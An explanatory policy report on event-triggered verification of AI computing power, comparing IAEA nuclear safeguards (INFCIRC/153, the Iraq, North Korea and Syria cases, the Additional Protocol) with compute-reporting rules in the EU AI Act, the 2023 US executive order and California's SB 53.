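# Verifying where AI computing power is and how it is used through event-triggered reports and inspections

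## What does event-triggered verification of computing power mean?

Event-triggered verification is a way to check that owners of AI chips follow agreed rules without constantly monitoring the chips. The owner must report certain defined events, such as moving chips to another building or running a training job above a set size. An inspector then checks the report, and can also act on signs that the owner did not report, such as a broken seal. Researchers took the idea from nuclear safeguards, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use. The rules could come from a national law or a treaty. Treaties are harder to verify because the inspected party may be a government with large resources for hiding a violation.

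### Why the rules attach to chips

Compute means the computing power used to train or run AI systems, and the specialised chips that supply it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes it as the most prominent lever in both existing AI law and proposed international agreements. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, explains why. The most capable AI systems need a great deal of compute. Large clusters of chips take up physical space, so outsiders can detect them. A government can restrict access to chips, whereas anyone who has an algorithm or a dataset can copy it. Chips are also countable, and few companies control their supply. One manufacturer, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced ones.

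*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes that chips are a better thing for inspectors to account for than electricity, data or algorithms. Electricity has too many other uses, and stored data and algorithms take up too little space to find. But chips are only a stand-in for what regulators care about, which is what an AI system can do. Limiting a model to a certain number of operations may or may not prevent a dangerous capability, and the paper leaves that question to separate analysis.

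FLOP measures the size of a computing job in arithmetic operations, and FLOP/s measures the speed of hardware in operations per second. The European Union's AI Act uses job size to place extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The American Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which the Trump administration revoked in January 2025, used hardware speed as well as job size. It required reports on clusters with fast networking that were capable of more than 10^20 operations per second.

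Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip (a data-centre processor built for AI work), has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic usual in training, so 10,000 of them have a combined peak of about 10^19 FLOP/s. Real training jobs achieve only part of that peak. At 40%, the 10,000 chips would need 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to perform 10^25 FLOP. A data centre at a tenth of the American speed threshold could therefore exceed the European job threshold in a month.

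Since chips differ in speed, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same performance. A thousand chips that are each twice as fast as an H100 count as 2,000 H100-equivalents. The conversion is rough because it depends on the kind of arithmetic used for the comparison and leaves out memory and the links between chips, which matter a great deal in large training jobs.

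### Location and use, correctness and completeness

Verification usually starts from a declaration, in which an owner or a state lists its chips, where they are and what they do. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a possible location declaration, in which states would give an international organisation the locations, technical specifications and unique identifiers of their advanced AI chips. States would be allowed to keep data-centre chips only in factories, data centres, storage sites and elimination facilities, or in transit between these for a limited time.

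An inspector who has found every chip on such a list still cannot tell whether the owner is using them to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. Baker and colleagues would therefore require owners to declare which chips they own and how they use them, including the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), data and code involved. Because these are an AI company's most valuable secrets, the proposal relies on technology that would let an inspector test the information without seeing it, but much of that technology is not yet secure enough.

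*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also treats location and use as separate problems. It proposes verifying location by counting the chips once and then keeping them under watch, and verifying use by accounting for the chips' time. The operator keeps a register of jobs, the inspector checks it, and both then assess whether the unexplained time would be enough for a violation. In a 30-day month, 10,000 chips supply 7.2 million chip-hours. If the inspector can account for 6.5 million of them, the remaining 700,000 would be enough for a hidden job of about 10^24 FLOP at the speed assumed above.

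A declaration can also be incorrect, if something it states is false, or incomplete, if it omits something it should include. An owner who declares 10,000 chips and has them where it claims has made a correct declaration, but it is incomplete if the owner keeps another 3,000 in a warehouse. Completeness is much harder to check, because the inspector has no list of what was omitted. Declarations of use have the same problem, since every job in the register may be genuine while the operator runs another one that it never entered. Baker and colleagues note that a cheating owner would choose whichever kind of violation the inspectors are least likely to catch, so good checks of declared chips add little if nobody looks for undeclared ones.

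### Four ways of timing a check

Periodic checks happen at set times, for example every January. They are simple to organise, but they give the owner time to prepare. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists borrowing nuclear material from another facility for the duration of an inspection among the methods a state could use for concealment. A chip owner could borrow servers in the same way, at least if the inspector counts them without reading serial numbers.

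Random checks come without warning and let the inspector check a sample instead of every chip. If 100 of 10,000 declared chips are missing and the inspector picks 100 serial numbers at random from the list, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of the chosen chips is missing.

With event-triggered checks, inspectors act when something changes. This saves effort in quiet periods, but someone has to define the right event beforehand and someone has to notice it. Continuous monitoring avoids that dependence by collecting and reviewing data all the time. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), relies heavily on continuous monitoring, with tamper-proof cameras, on-site inspectors and repeat runs of declared jobs. Where these could not give enough assurance, operators would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors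 or other approved methods would continually confirm that they stayed off.

An event-triggered system still needs some of the other checks. A report that 500 chips have moved is of little use to an inspector who never knew how many there were. Safeguards specialists use the term "continuity of knowledge" for an unbroken basis for believing that what an inspector checked earlier has not changed since. Inspectors must first attain this knowledge and then maintain it, as the title of *Attaining and Maintaining a Continuity of Knowledge to Draw Safeguards Conclusions* (2014) indicates. For chips, that means making an initial count before relying on any trigger.

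### Who notices the event, and who looks at the records

A trigger is a defined event that creates a duty to report or a right to inspect. Some triggers can be noticed only by the owner. For example, the operator of a data centre knows how large its training job has grown, but an outsider usually does not. These triggers work well against carelessness, but a deliberate cheat can evade them by staying silent. Inspectors can observe other triggers themselves, such as a damaged seal, a serial number at the wrong site, or power use that does not fit the declared job. These do not depend on the owner's honesty, but inspectors need access or instruments in the right place to detect them.

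A duty to report is still some use against a dishonest owner. If an inspector finds a broken seal that nobody reported, the failure to report it is itself a violation, even before anyone knows what happened behind the seal. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest that when a violation is discovered in a rented data centre, a cloud provider or government that could reasonably have detected it but did not report it may be complicit.

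Event-triggered checking can also work with continuous recording. IAEA cameras and radiation detectors record long operations, such as the refuelling of a reactor, with no inspector present. The agency either receives the data in real time or reviews them at a later inspection. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language account of Scher and Thiergart's report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes an equivalent for chips, in which data centres log their activities for a later audit. If the inspector opens those logs only after a trigger, the review is event-triggered even though the recording is continuous. The inspector then sees less of the owner's business and needs fewer staff. However, evidence of a violation may go unread for months until some event gives the inspector a reason to look, and it is worthless if the owner has meanwhile found a way to alter the log.

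### What containment means for chips

Many triggers concern containment, the physical or network barriers that keep chips or data within a declared boundary. In nuclear safeguards, the barrier may be a locked container with a uniquely numbered seal that nobody can open without leaving a trace. According to the IAEA, an inspector must examine the container, the seal and the means of attaching the seal before trusting the barrier. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) identifies these seals as the most significant precedent for inspecting AI hardware in detail.

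The direct counterpart to a sealed drum of uranium is a sealed rack of chips or a sealed building. The seal helps show that the chips are still where the inspector counted them, but it shows much less about what they are doing, because chips can keep computing while sealed. Racks also need repairs, so operators would have legitimate reasons to open them, and some triggers would be false alarms.

Containment could instead mean a fixed set of interconnected chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection would carry the text that a finished model produces, but not the gradients, the large volumes of corrections that chips exchange when they train a model together. This limits the size of the job. At the speed assumed earlier, 128 H100s working alone would need about six years to perform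 10^25 FLOP. The event to look for is a new cable or a faster connection, which can appear without any chips moving.

Verification can also cover the data entering and leaving a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway on every link between a data centre and the outside world. The gateway records a hash of all traffic, a short fingerprint that the inspector cannot use to reconstruct the original. The inspector can later pick a record and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility for checking. This makes it hard to carry the results of a secret job out through the monitored links, but it does not directly stop anyone from running the job. The design also needs separate physical monitoring to rule out a hidden connection.

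### An imaginary data centre

Suppose an operator declares one data centre with 10,000 H100s. In January inspectors visit, read every serial number and seal the racks. They now have a correct record of where the chips are. Three events follow during the year.

In March the operator reports that it has moved 2,000 chips to a second site. The inspectors learn which chips the operator claims to have moved, when, and where to. They do not yet know whether the chips arrived, whether only 2,000 left, or what the chips at either site are now computing. Inspectors can confirm the arrival by visiting the new site, but they need a second count at the old site to confirm that the other 8,000 stayed. If the rules set a time limit for transit, chips that do not arrive by the deadline are another trigger.

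In June a technician breaks a seal while replacing a failed power supply, and the operator reports it. The broken seal shows that someone opened the barrier, but not that a chip is missing. The IAEA likewise does not treat an anomaly in one of its own seals as proof that material was removed; only checking the material can settle that. The inspectors return and find every serial number in place. They again know where the chips are, but not whether the chips were there the whole time, because someone could have taken some out and brought them back. An electronic seal that logs each opening would shorten the period in doubt, perhaps to an hour. With a simple metal seal and no report from the operator, that period could extend back to the previous visit.

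In September the operator reports that a training job on the remaining 8,000 chips has passed 10^25 FLOP. The inspectors can roughly check this figure. At 40% of full speed, the job should have taken about 36 days, so if the operator says it started only ten days earlier, either the figure is wrong or other chips took part. Those could include the 2,000 chips at the second site, since developers can spread one training job over several locations. The report doesn't show what the model can do or whether the operator left out other jobs.

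The operator could also have hidden the September event more easily than the others, because nothing moved and no seal broke. Without logs or a gateway, the inspectors would probably have had no sign of the job unless the operator chose to report it. Regulators are in a similar position under current AI laws. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on compute figures reported by developers, with no independent technical means of checking them.

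All three events concern chips on the January list. If the operator had bought 12,000 chips and put 2,000 of them in a building it never declared, there would be no seal to break and no move to report, so the inspectors would need other ways of finding the building.

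## How do nuclear safeguards turn an event into a report and an inspection?

Nuclear inspectors have to deal with hidden buildings as well as broken seals. A country without nuclear weapons that joins the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) must accept IAEA inspections under a comprehensive safeguards agreement. These agreements follow a 1972 model text, INFCIRC/153, which sets out what a state must report, how quickly, and when inspectors may visit. Only a few of its paragraphs deal with unusual events, and these depend on the inventories, regular reports and routine visits that most of the text sets up.

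### The inventory and the regular reports

A state first lists its nuclear material in an initial report, due within 30 days of the end of the month in which its safeguards agreement takes effect. It also gives the IAEA the design of each nuclear facility and must announce relevant design changes early enough for inspectors to adapt. The IAEA builds an inventory from the initial report and sends inspectors to check it. During this first phase, inspectors may go anywhere the report or their own inspections indicate nuclear material is present.

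To account for nuclear material, the IAEA divides facilities into "material balance areas", zones where the operator can measure everything that enters and leaves. When the amount of material in an area changes, for example through a delivery or production in a reactor, the state must send an inventory-change report within 30 days of the end of the month in which the change occurred. The IAEA may therefore not learn of a shipment on 1 March until 30 April. The operator also takes a physical inventory periodically, and the state has 30 days to report the result.

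Suppose an area starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 120 kg and ships 100 kg. The books then show 520 kg. If the operator measures only 518 kg, the other 2 kg is "material unaccounted for". Someone may have stolen it, but with powders and liquids the gap may also be a measurement error, so the IAEA has to state how accurate the figure is. Chips are easier to account for because they are separate items with serial numbers. If the books show 520 chips and the inspector finds 518, either two chips are missing or someone has made a mistake.

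The model agreement also has a weighted unit, the effective kilogram, which is roughly analogous to the H100-equivalent for chips. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the number of effective kilograms is the weight in kilograms times the square of the enrichment, so 1,000 kg at 4% counts as 1,000 × 0.04² = 1.6.

### Two events that a state must report without delay

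Monthly reports are too slow for responding to a theft, so paragraph 68 requires a special report "without delay" in two cases. The first is when an unusual incident leads the state to believe that more material than an agreed limit is, or may be, missing. The second is when containment changes unexpectedly in a way that makes it possible for someone to remove material without authorisation. A hole in the wall of a store could require a report even if all the material is still inside. For international shipments, a significant delay on the way may also count as a sign of loss.

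The loss limit and the description of the normal barriers are in the Subsidiary Arrangements, a detailed document that the state and the IAEA negotiate after the main agreement. Each trigger depends on comparing what happened with what both sides wrote down earlier. Without a record of the normal barriers, for example, nobody could establish that they had unexpectedly changed.

A government usually learns of a loss from the company that runs the plant, so it needs a domestic rule requiring the company to report losses. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulation *§ 75.36 Special reports* (10 CFR 75.36) requires operators under IAEA safeguards to telephone the NRC immediately if they lose more material than their licence specifies, or if containment unexpectedly changes so that unauthorised removal becomes possible. As a nuclear-weapon state, the United States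 accepts safeguards voluntarily, and the rule applies mainly to facilities whose operators have received notice that they are subject to safeguards.

The American wording differs from the model in two ways that would matter for chips too. A licence can add events that the operator must report, so the regulator can tailor the triggers to a plant without renegotiating an international agreement. But the regulation refers to a loss that has happened, whereas paragraph 68 also covers one that may have happened. An operator that cannot find a container but expects it to turn up might reasonably think the American rule allows more time to report.

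### How an event leads to an inspection

On a routine inspection, IAEA staff may enter only the "strategic points" that the Subsidiary Arrangements specify, and look at the records. Paragraph 73 allows them to go beyond these limits in a special inspection. The IAEA can make a special inspection to check a special report, or if it considers the available information, including the state's own explanations and the results of routine inspections, inadequate for its responsibilities. In the second case, it needs neither a report from the state nor proof of a violation.

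Paragraph 77 requires the state and the IAEA to consult before a special inspection, and the IAEA needs the state's agreement to see additional places or information. If they disagree, the dispute can go to three arbitrators. The IAEA's Board of Governors, in which member states vote, can avoid this delay by deciding under paragraph 18 that an action is "essential and urgent" and calling on the state to act at once, whether or not arbitration has begun.

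Paragraph 84 also allows surprise visits. The IAEA normally gives 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at the most sensitive facilities and a week's notice elsewhere, but it may carry out some routine inspections, chosen at random, without notice. These visits still cover only the agreed strategic points, and inspectors must consult the state before going to a place it has not declared. A government with something to hide therefore gets more warning of a visit to an undeclared site, which is the more serious case. The model agreement also has no equivalent of the challenge inspections that some other treaties let one state demand of another.

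### How much depends on seals and cameras

INFCIRC/153 treats material accountancy as the most important measure, with containment and surveillance as complements. Inspectors may attach seals and install cameras or other instruments if the Subsidiary Arrangements provide for them. These devices preserve continuity of knowledge between visits. If a seal on a store is intact and the inspectors trust it, they can rely on their last measurement of the contents and may not have to measure everything again.

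The limits on routine inspection give a rough idea of how much work this saves. The agreement sets them in inspector-days, with 300 equal to a year's work for one person. Each reactor or sealed store adds 50 inspector-days a year to the state's maximum. For other large facilities with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, the annual maximum is 30 times the square root of the effective kilograms, and never less than 450 inspector-days. A plant with 400 effective kilograms could therefore receive 600 inspector-days a year, or two people working full-time. The limit for a sealed store is at most a ninth of the limit for one of these facilities. Seals explain only part of the difference, because material in a store also stays in the same form, while a processing plant keeps changing it.

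Inspectors also discover events that nobody reported. *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), written for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, by former IAEA safeguards head Olli Heinonen, explains how the agency classifies them. An unexplained event on camera footage, or a mismatch between inspectors' observations and the plant's records, is a discrepancy. If the discrepancy involves a "significant quantity" of material, it becomes a possible anomaly and goes to the Director General, the agency's head. For plutonium, a significant quantity is 8 kg, roughly the amount at which the IAEA can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. Refusing inspectors access and making unreported changes to a facility's design are also anomalies. In every case, the state first gets a chance to explain.

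Special reports therefore depend on extensive ongoing work, including inventories and seals. A chip agreement that copied paragraph 68 without these would rely on the owner to report honestly.

### What happened in Iraq and Romania

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement while it ran a secret weapons programme. Special reports could not expose undeclared facilities, because nobody had agreed on loss limits or barriers for those facilities. In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare all its nuclear weapons work and gave the IAEA wider powers than the safeguards agreement did. Inspections in May and June raised questions that led Iraq to amend its declaration, and the IAEA's Board found Iraq in non-compliance on 18 July.

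The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Nuclear Inspection* reported in January 1992 that Hans Blix, then Director General of the IAEA, wanted to use special inspections more and to set up an office to collect intelligence about nuclear programmes. According to the newspaper, the IAEA had made only about half a dozen special inspections in 20 years. *IAEA Safeguards* (Rockwood, Mayhew and colleagues, 2019) gives a lower figure of three formal uses before 1991, all at declared locations. That figure relies on a former staff member's account, and the newspaper may have included less formal cases. Either way, the IAEA had hardly used special inspections, and apparently never to look for a hidden site.

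In 1992 the Board reaffirmed that the IAEA could carry out special inspections at any location in a state with a comprehensive agreement, if it had reason to believe that unreported nuclear activities were going on there. The Board expected these inspections to be rare. The legal basis already existed. Rockwood and colleagues recount that, during the negotiation of INFCIRC/153, the other negotiators rejected South Africa's proposal to limit inspections to the material that a state reported.

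Romania used the event-triggered rules on itself, almost exactly as they are written. In May 1992, its new government sent the IAEA a special report on small laboratory experiments in nuclear fuel reprocessing that the previous government had secretly carried out in 1985, and asked for a special inspection. The Board passed the case to the Security Council for information only. Rockwood and colleagues explain that the new government wanted a fresh start. The report came more than six years after the experiments, and only because the government had changed.

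### North Korea's refusal

According to Rockwood and colleagues, as of 2019 North Korea was the only country where the IAEA had formally demanded a special inspection of undeclared locations. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) describes what led to the demand. North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect on 10 April 1992. Its initial report, submitted on 4 May, declared some plutonium and liquid waste, which North Korea attributed to a single round of fuel reprocessing in 1990. Inspectors took samples and by July had begun to find inconsistencies. The characteristics of the plutonium and the waste did not match each other or the declared history of the fuel.

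The IAEA could not rule out that North Korea had separated grams or kilograms more plutonium than it had declared. It wanted samples from two sites that it believed held nuclear waste. Officials had briefly visited one in September and seen what looked like a one-storey building, but later information indicated that it also had a level below ground. North Korea refused further access, arguing that the sites were military and that the IAEA was using information from a third party. The agency answered that military sites were not exempt from inspection, and that its own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration.

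On 9 February 1993 the Director General asked North Korea for access under the second ground in paragraph 73, which is that the information available is inadequate. Talks failed, and on 25 February the Board decided that access was essential and urgent. A former IAEA official says, in recollections published by the American national laboratory PNNL, that images were enough to persuade the Board. They showed that a waste area had been covered with earth, grass and trees. On 12 March North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT, and four days later it wrote that it could not receive the inspectors. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported the case to the Security Council.

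The formal request came about seven months after the first inconsistencies, and the finding of non-compliance followed seven weeks later. Measurements at a declared plant had raised the suspicion, and the procedure for unusual events turned it into a formal demand, but the procedure did not get inspectors into the buildings. The IAEA works with the consent of states and cannot enforce its demands by itself. Ansari expects any similar body for AI to have the same limit.

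In spring 1994 North Korea began to unload spent fuel from its 5-megawatt reactor without letting the IAEA apply its standard measures, and the agency lost information that a delayed inspection could not easily replace. According to UNIDIR, the agency's Board concluded that this prevented the IAEA from verifying the history of the reactor core and whether anyone had diverted material from it. A later count would show how much fuel there was, but not necessarily when each part had been in the reactor. Inspectors would face a similar problem with chips that had run for months without logs.

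### Syria, and the cases as a whole

In September 2007 Israel destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in Syria, and the IAEA later received information that it had been a nuclear reactor. Syria was obliged to report the planning and construction of any nuclear facility. The IAEA asked to visit, and in June 2008 its inspectors took samples at the site that contained particles of processed uranium. Three specialists called for a special inspection in a 2009 article for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, but the IAEA never formally demanded one.

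Instead the IAEA kept asking for access and explanations. In 2011 it concluded that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared, and the Board found Syria in non-compliance. That October Syria offered conditional access to Dair Alzour but refused to discuss the other places the agency wanted to see, and by early 2020 the agency had made no further progress. The duty to report still had some use, since the Board based its finding on Syria's failure to declare the construction and provide the design, but the finding came almost four years after the building was gone.

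Rockwood and colleagues write that the IAEA has generally been reluctant to invoke special inspections, and that disuse has weakened the power. They also recall an argument inside the agency that compared the Board to a politically divided jury. The IAEA does not legally have to show that a suspicious place contains nuclear material, but it can win support more easily when the link to nuclear material is closer. A chip inspectorate would have more trouble winning support, because a suspicious building full of servers may be an ordinary data centre.

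UNIDIR lists eight breaches of comprehensive safeguards agreements that IAEA Directors General had reported to the agency's Board by 2020. Romania, Libya and South Korea disclosed their own activities. In North Korea and Egypt, the IAEA found inconsistencies by comparing the state's information with other evidence. Discovery of the breaches in Iraq, Iran and Syria depended on a war, public reports or information from outside the agency. UNIDIR mentions a special report only for Romania. The list leaves out losses that a special report may have resolved without publicity and violations that the risk of detection may have prevented, so it cannot show how well the triggers work in ordinary cases, but it does suggest that they seldom expose a government that wants to cheat.

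### What the Additional Protocol changed

After Iraq, the IAEA developed the Model Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997. A state that voluntarily adopts it on top of its safeguards agreement must give information about all stages of its nuclear industry, from mining to waste, and about related research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors also gain "complementary access". To resolve a question or an inconsistency in the state's information, they can request access to an undeclared location and take environmental samples there. If the samples do not settle the matter, inspectors can look around the location and measure radiation.

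Complementary access covers much of what special inspections were for, and a state may find a request for it easier to accept because such requests are a normal part of the protocol. Rockwood and colleagues still see a need for special inspections because some states have no protocol and others might object that a request has nothing to do with the information they provided. The IAEA may also need documents, or want to do something other than take samples.

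None of UNIDIR's eight states had a protocol in force at the time of its breach. This is weaker evidence for the protocol than it may seem, because three of the cases became known before the protocol existed, and a state with a secret programme has a reason not to sign. South Korea is a better example. Its protocol took effect in February 2004, and that August, while submitting its first declaration under the protocol, the government told the IAEA about unreported experiments in 2000 that had enriched milligrams of uranium. The wider duty to declare brought out activity that had gone unreported under the older one, at least in a state willing to cooperate.

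The protocol's annexes, which list the activities and equipment that states must report, have also become outdated. The Board can amend them through a simplified procedure, but by 2019 it had never done so. By then, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their export controls, had reached the thirteenth version of its own equipment list. A list of reportable AI chips would probably become outdated much faster, since manufacturers regularly release new models.

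Many states also report badly without any sign of a secret programme. Rockwood and colleagues note that over 30% of states with a protocol had reporting problems over a recent five-year period. At the end of 2017, a quarter of the states with safeguards agreements had no national safeguards authority or contact point. Some governments lack staff or do not know the rules. A missing report is therefore a reason to ask questions, but it is weak evidence of cheating until inspectors know how reliably the state usually reports.

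### Which nuclear tools could work for chips

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 of the IAEA's tools separately, whereas discussions of an "IAEA for AI" often treat the agency as a single model to copy or reject. The tools cover the three kinds of information that the IAEA compares when it evaluates a state: what the state provides, what inspectors collect, and what other sources contain. For each tool, Krawec looks for an equivalent in AI development and in compute. She then considers how complex the equivalent would be to build, whether it needs international cooperation, who would want to implement it, and whether it could be ready within about a year.

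Krawec discusses three tools in detail. She rates a database of public information as highly feasible. The IAEA's version collects news, scientific articles and other material twice a day, and analysts check the entries for their assigned countries. Independent researchers could build something similar for AI without permission from any company or government. She gives a medium feasibility rating to voluntary reporting, in which developers would publish extra information such as summaries of their compute use, because it depends on their willingness. She gives a low rating to a compulsory hardware inventory, modelled on the list of nuclear material that each facility submits.

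Krawec considers the inventory sound in concept but rates it low because no international body has the power to demand it, not because chips are hard to count. Her ratings are one researcher's judgements about what could happen soon, and she does not test how well any tool would detect a violation. Of the three tools, the inventory is the one event-triggered verification needs most. A public database is much easier to create, but it could only point inspectors towards places to check. A national government could avoid part of the problem by requiring inventories from data centres on its own territory, as the United States does for nuclear plants.

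Baker and colleagues also started from the IAEA and borrowed its distinction between correct and complete declarations. Among other criteria, such as false alarms and confidentiality, they assessed possible AI mechanisms by how likely each was to catch a highly motivated major government quickly. This is a harder test than Krawec's and closer to what happened in North Korea.

### Where the comparison with nuclear material breaks down

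Chips suit the accounting side of safeguards well. Since only a few companies make them, an inspectorate could compare sales records with owners' declarations. In some ways chips are easier to account for than nuclear material, which operators melt, dissolve and mix. A chip remains identifiable from manufacture to disposal, unless someone removes or falsifies its markings.

But nuclear material carries physical evidence of its past. In North Korea, the plutonium did not match what the government had declared. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that inspectors can count centrifuges, measure isotopes and detect traces of fissile material, while AI capabilities have no equivalent.

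The paper adds that a nuclear inspector does not have to be as skilled as the people being inspected, whereas someone testing what an AI system can do may have to be. With chips, inspectors would have no sample to take and would depend on logs.

Dangerous uses of AI chips are also harder to separate from ordinary ones than dangerous uses of nuclear material. Nuclear safeguards look for the diversion of material to weapons, and inspectors have a fixed amount to watch for, such as 8 kg of plutonium. AI chips have many uses, and there is no comparable quantity at which a group of them becomes dangerous. Both triggers in paragraph 68 also concern material that has left or could leave, so copying them directly would cover where chips are but reveal little about how they are used.

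Nuclear plants can also have violations of use. UNIDIR's example of non-compliance is an operator secretly producing highly enriched uranium in a declared enrichment plant. Inspectors can look for this by sampling, which again depends on physical traces. The main nuclear rules would translate to chips roughly as follows.

| Nuclear rule | Possible version for chips | What inspectors would still not know |
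|---|---|---|
| The state reports each inventory change | The owner reports chips that it buys, moves or scraps | What the chips are computing |
| The state reports a possible loss above an agreed limit | The owner reports missing chips above an agreed number of H100-equivalents | Whether the owner has other chips that it never declared |
| The state reports an unexpected change in containment | The owner reports a broken seal or a new network connection | Whether the owner is misusing chips behind intact barriers |
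| The IAEA seeks a special inspection because its information is inadequate | Inspectors seek access because chip counts, power use and job records do not fit together | Whether the state will let them in |

A rule about how AI computing power is used would need a trigger that INFCIRC/153 does not contain, such as a training job that exceeds a set number of operations.

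## What must be reported when an AI developer crosses a computing threshold?

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that trains a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^25 FLOP and puts it on the European market must notify the European Commission. California and New York use a higher threshold, 10^26 FLOP, mainly to decide which developers their laws cover. The reporting deadlines in those laws concern safety incidents. A 2023 US federal order, no longer in force, covered both large training jobs and large clusters of chips. Under all of these rules, the developer or the owner of the chips measures the computing power.

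### The European notice

The AI Act presumes that a model above its threshold has capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and calls it a model with "systemic risk". The provider, the company that puts the model on the market under its own name, then has extra duties such as safety testing, incident reporting and protection against theft. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, an online copy of the rule as it stood in July 2026, the provider must send its notice without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets the condition or after "it becomes known that it will be met".

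The second starting point matters because developers plan large training runs well in advance. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore tell providers to estimate the total before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider has two weeks from then to notify the Commission. If it is below, the provider should track its compute use throughout the model's life and notify the Commission if the total will pass the threshold. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

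A provider's notice to the European Commission must include the estimated compute to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how the provider made the estimate. The Commission cannot learn from either item where the chips are. Providers must also keep technical documentation on the training process, computing resources and energy consumption. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this documentation is available to its AI Office on request.

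A provider can calculate the total computation from its hardware or from the model. The hardware formula is C = N × L × H × U, where C is the total, N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is the peak speed of a chip, and U is the share of that speed the job achieves.

The other method, which works for some common types of language model, is C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) used in training. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens would take about 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP to train, just over the threshold. An official who had the inputs for both formulas could check whether the two results agree, although all the inputs would still come from the provider.

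Estimates may be off by up to 30%. A provider that estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP might have used 1.04 × 10^25, and so could pass the threshold without knowing. A likely source of error is U, the share of peak speed at which the chips run. If 10,000 chips run for 29 days, the total is about 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP at 35% of peak speed and 1.1 × 10^25 at 45%, so an inspector who knew only the number of chips and the running time could not tell whether the job had passed the threshold.

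The provider may argue that its model is not among the most advanced despite the compute used to train it. It has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. If a provider sends no notice, the Commission may itself classify the model and impose a fine, but it first has to learn that the model exists. The duty to notify covers only models for the EU market. A developer that trained a model elsewhere and kept it off that market would not have to notify the Commission, so the notices cannot give a complete list of large training runs.

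The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model, appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* describes draft procedural rules that would extend this access to the model's weights and the infrastructure hosting it. These powers resemble a special inspection more than a routine one, because they don't involve regular visits to data centres to check chips against a list.

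The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Both sets concern how providers handle their models and do not audit the compute figures.

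### The American order of 2023

Executive Order 14110 had a job trigger and a hardware trigger. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes the job trigger, which required a developer to report if it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model used mainly genetic sequence data. The threshold for genetic data was lower because of concern about biological weapons, which shows that a regulator can set different thresholds for different uses. The developer had to tell the federal government about its training activities, who owned and possessed the model weights, and the results of safety tests in which people try to make the model misbehave.

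The hardware trigger of 10^20 operations per second corresponds to about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. The owner of a faster cluster had to report its existence, location and computing power. This report was closer to a nuclear declaration than the European notice is, because it covered location and did not depend on any particular job. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of its peak would need about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, so the government could have learned of the capacity before anyone used it for a reportable job.

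*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that the order also required cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. That would have provided a second report on some training jobs, from a company other than the developer. The paper proposes extending the checks to domestic customers, and criticises both the order and the EU's then proposed AI Act for lacking practical ways to detect violations, such as random spot checks.

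These duties ended when the order was withdrawn in January 2025, before the government had built a lasting system for them, so they offer little evidence about how well such reports work. Reporting rules under export controls are based on the sale and shipment of chips rather than the size of a training job.

### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for the developer's later fine-tuning and other material changes. A company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has started training such a model and has used, or intends to use, that much computing power. The definition can therefore apply on the first day of a training run, but the company does not have to tell the state that the run has begun.

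The developer must publish a report when it releases the model, with details such as the release date, languages and intended uses. It does not have to disclose the training compute. Developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million must add summaries of their risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. These confidential summaries are the only regular reports to the state about models that a company has not released.

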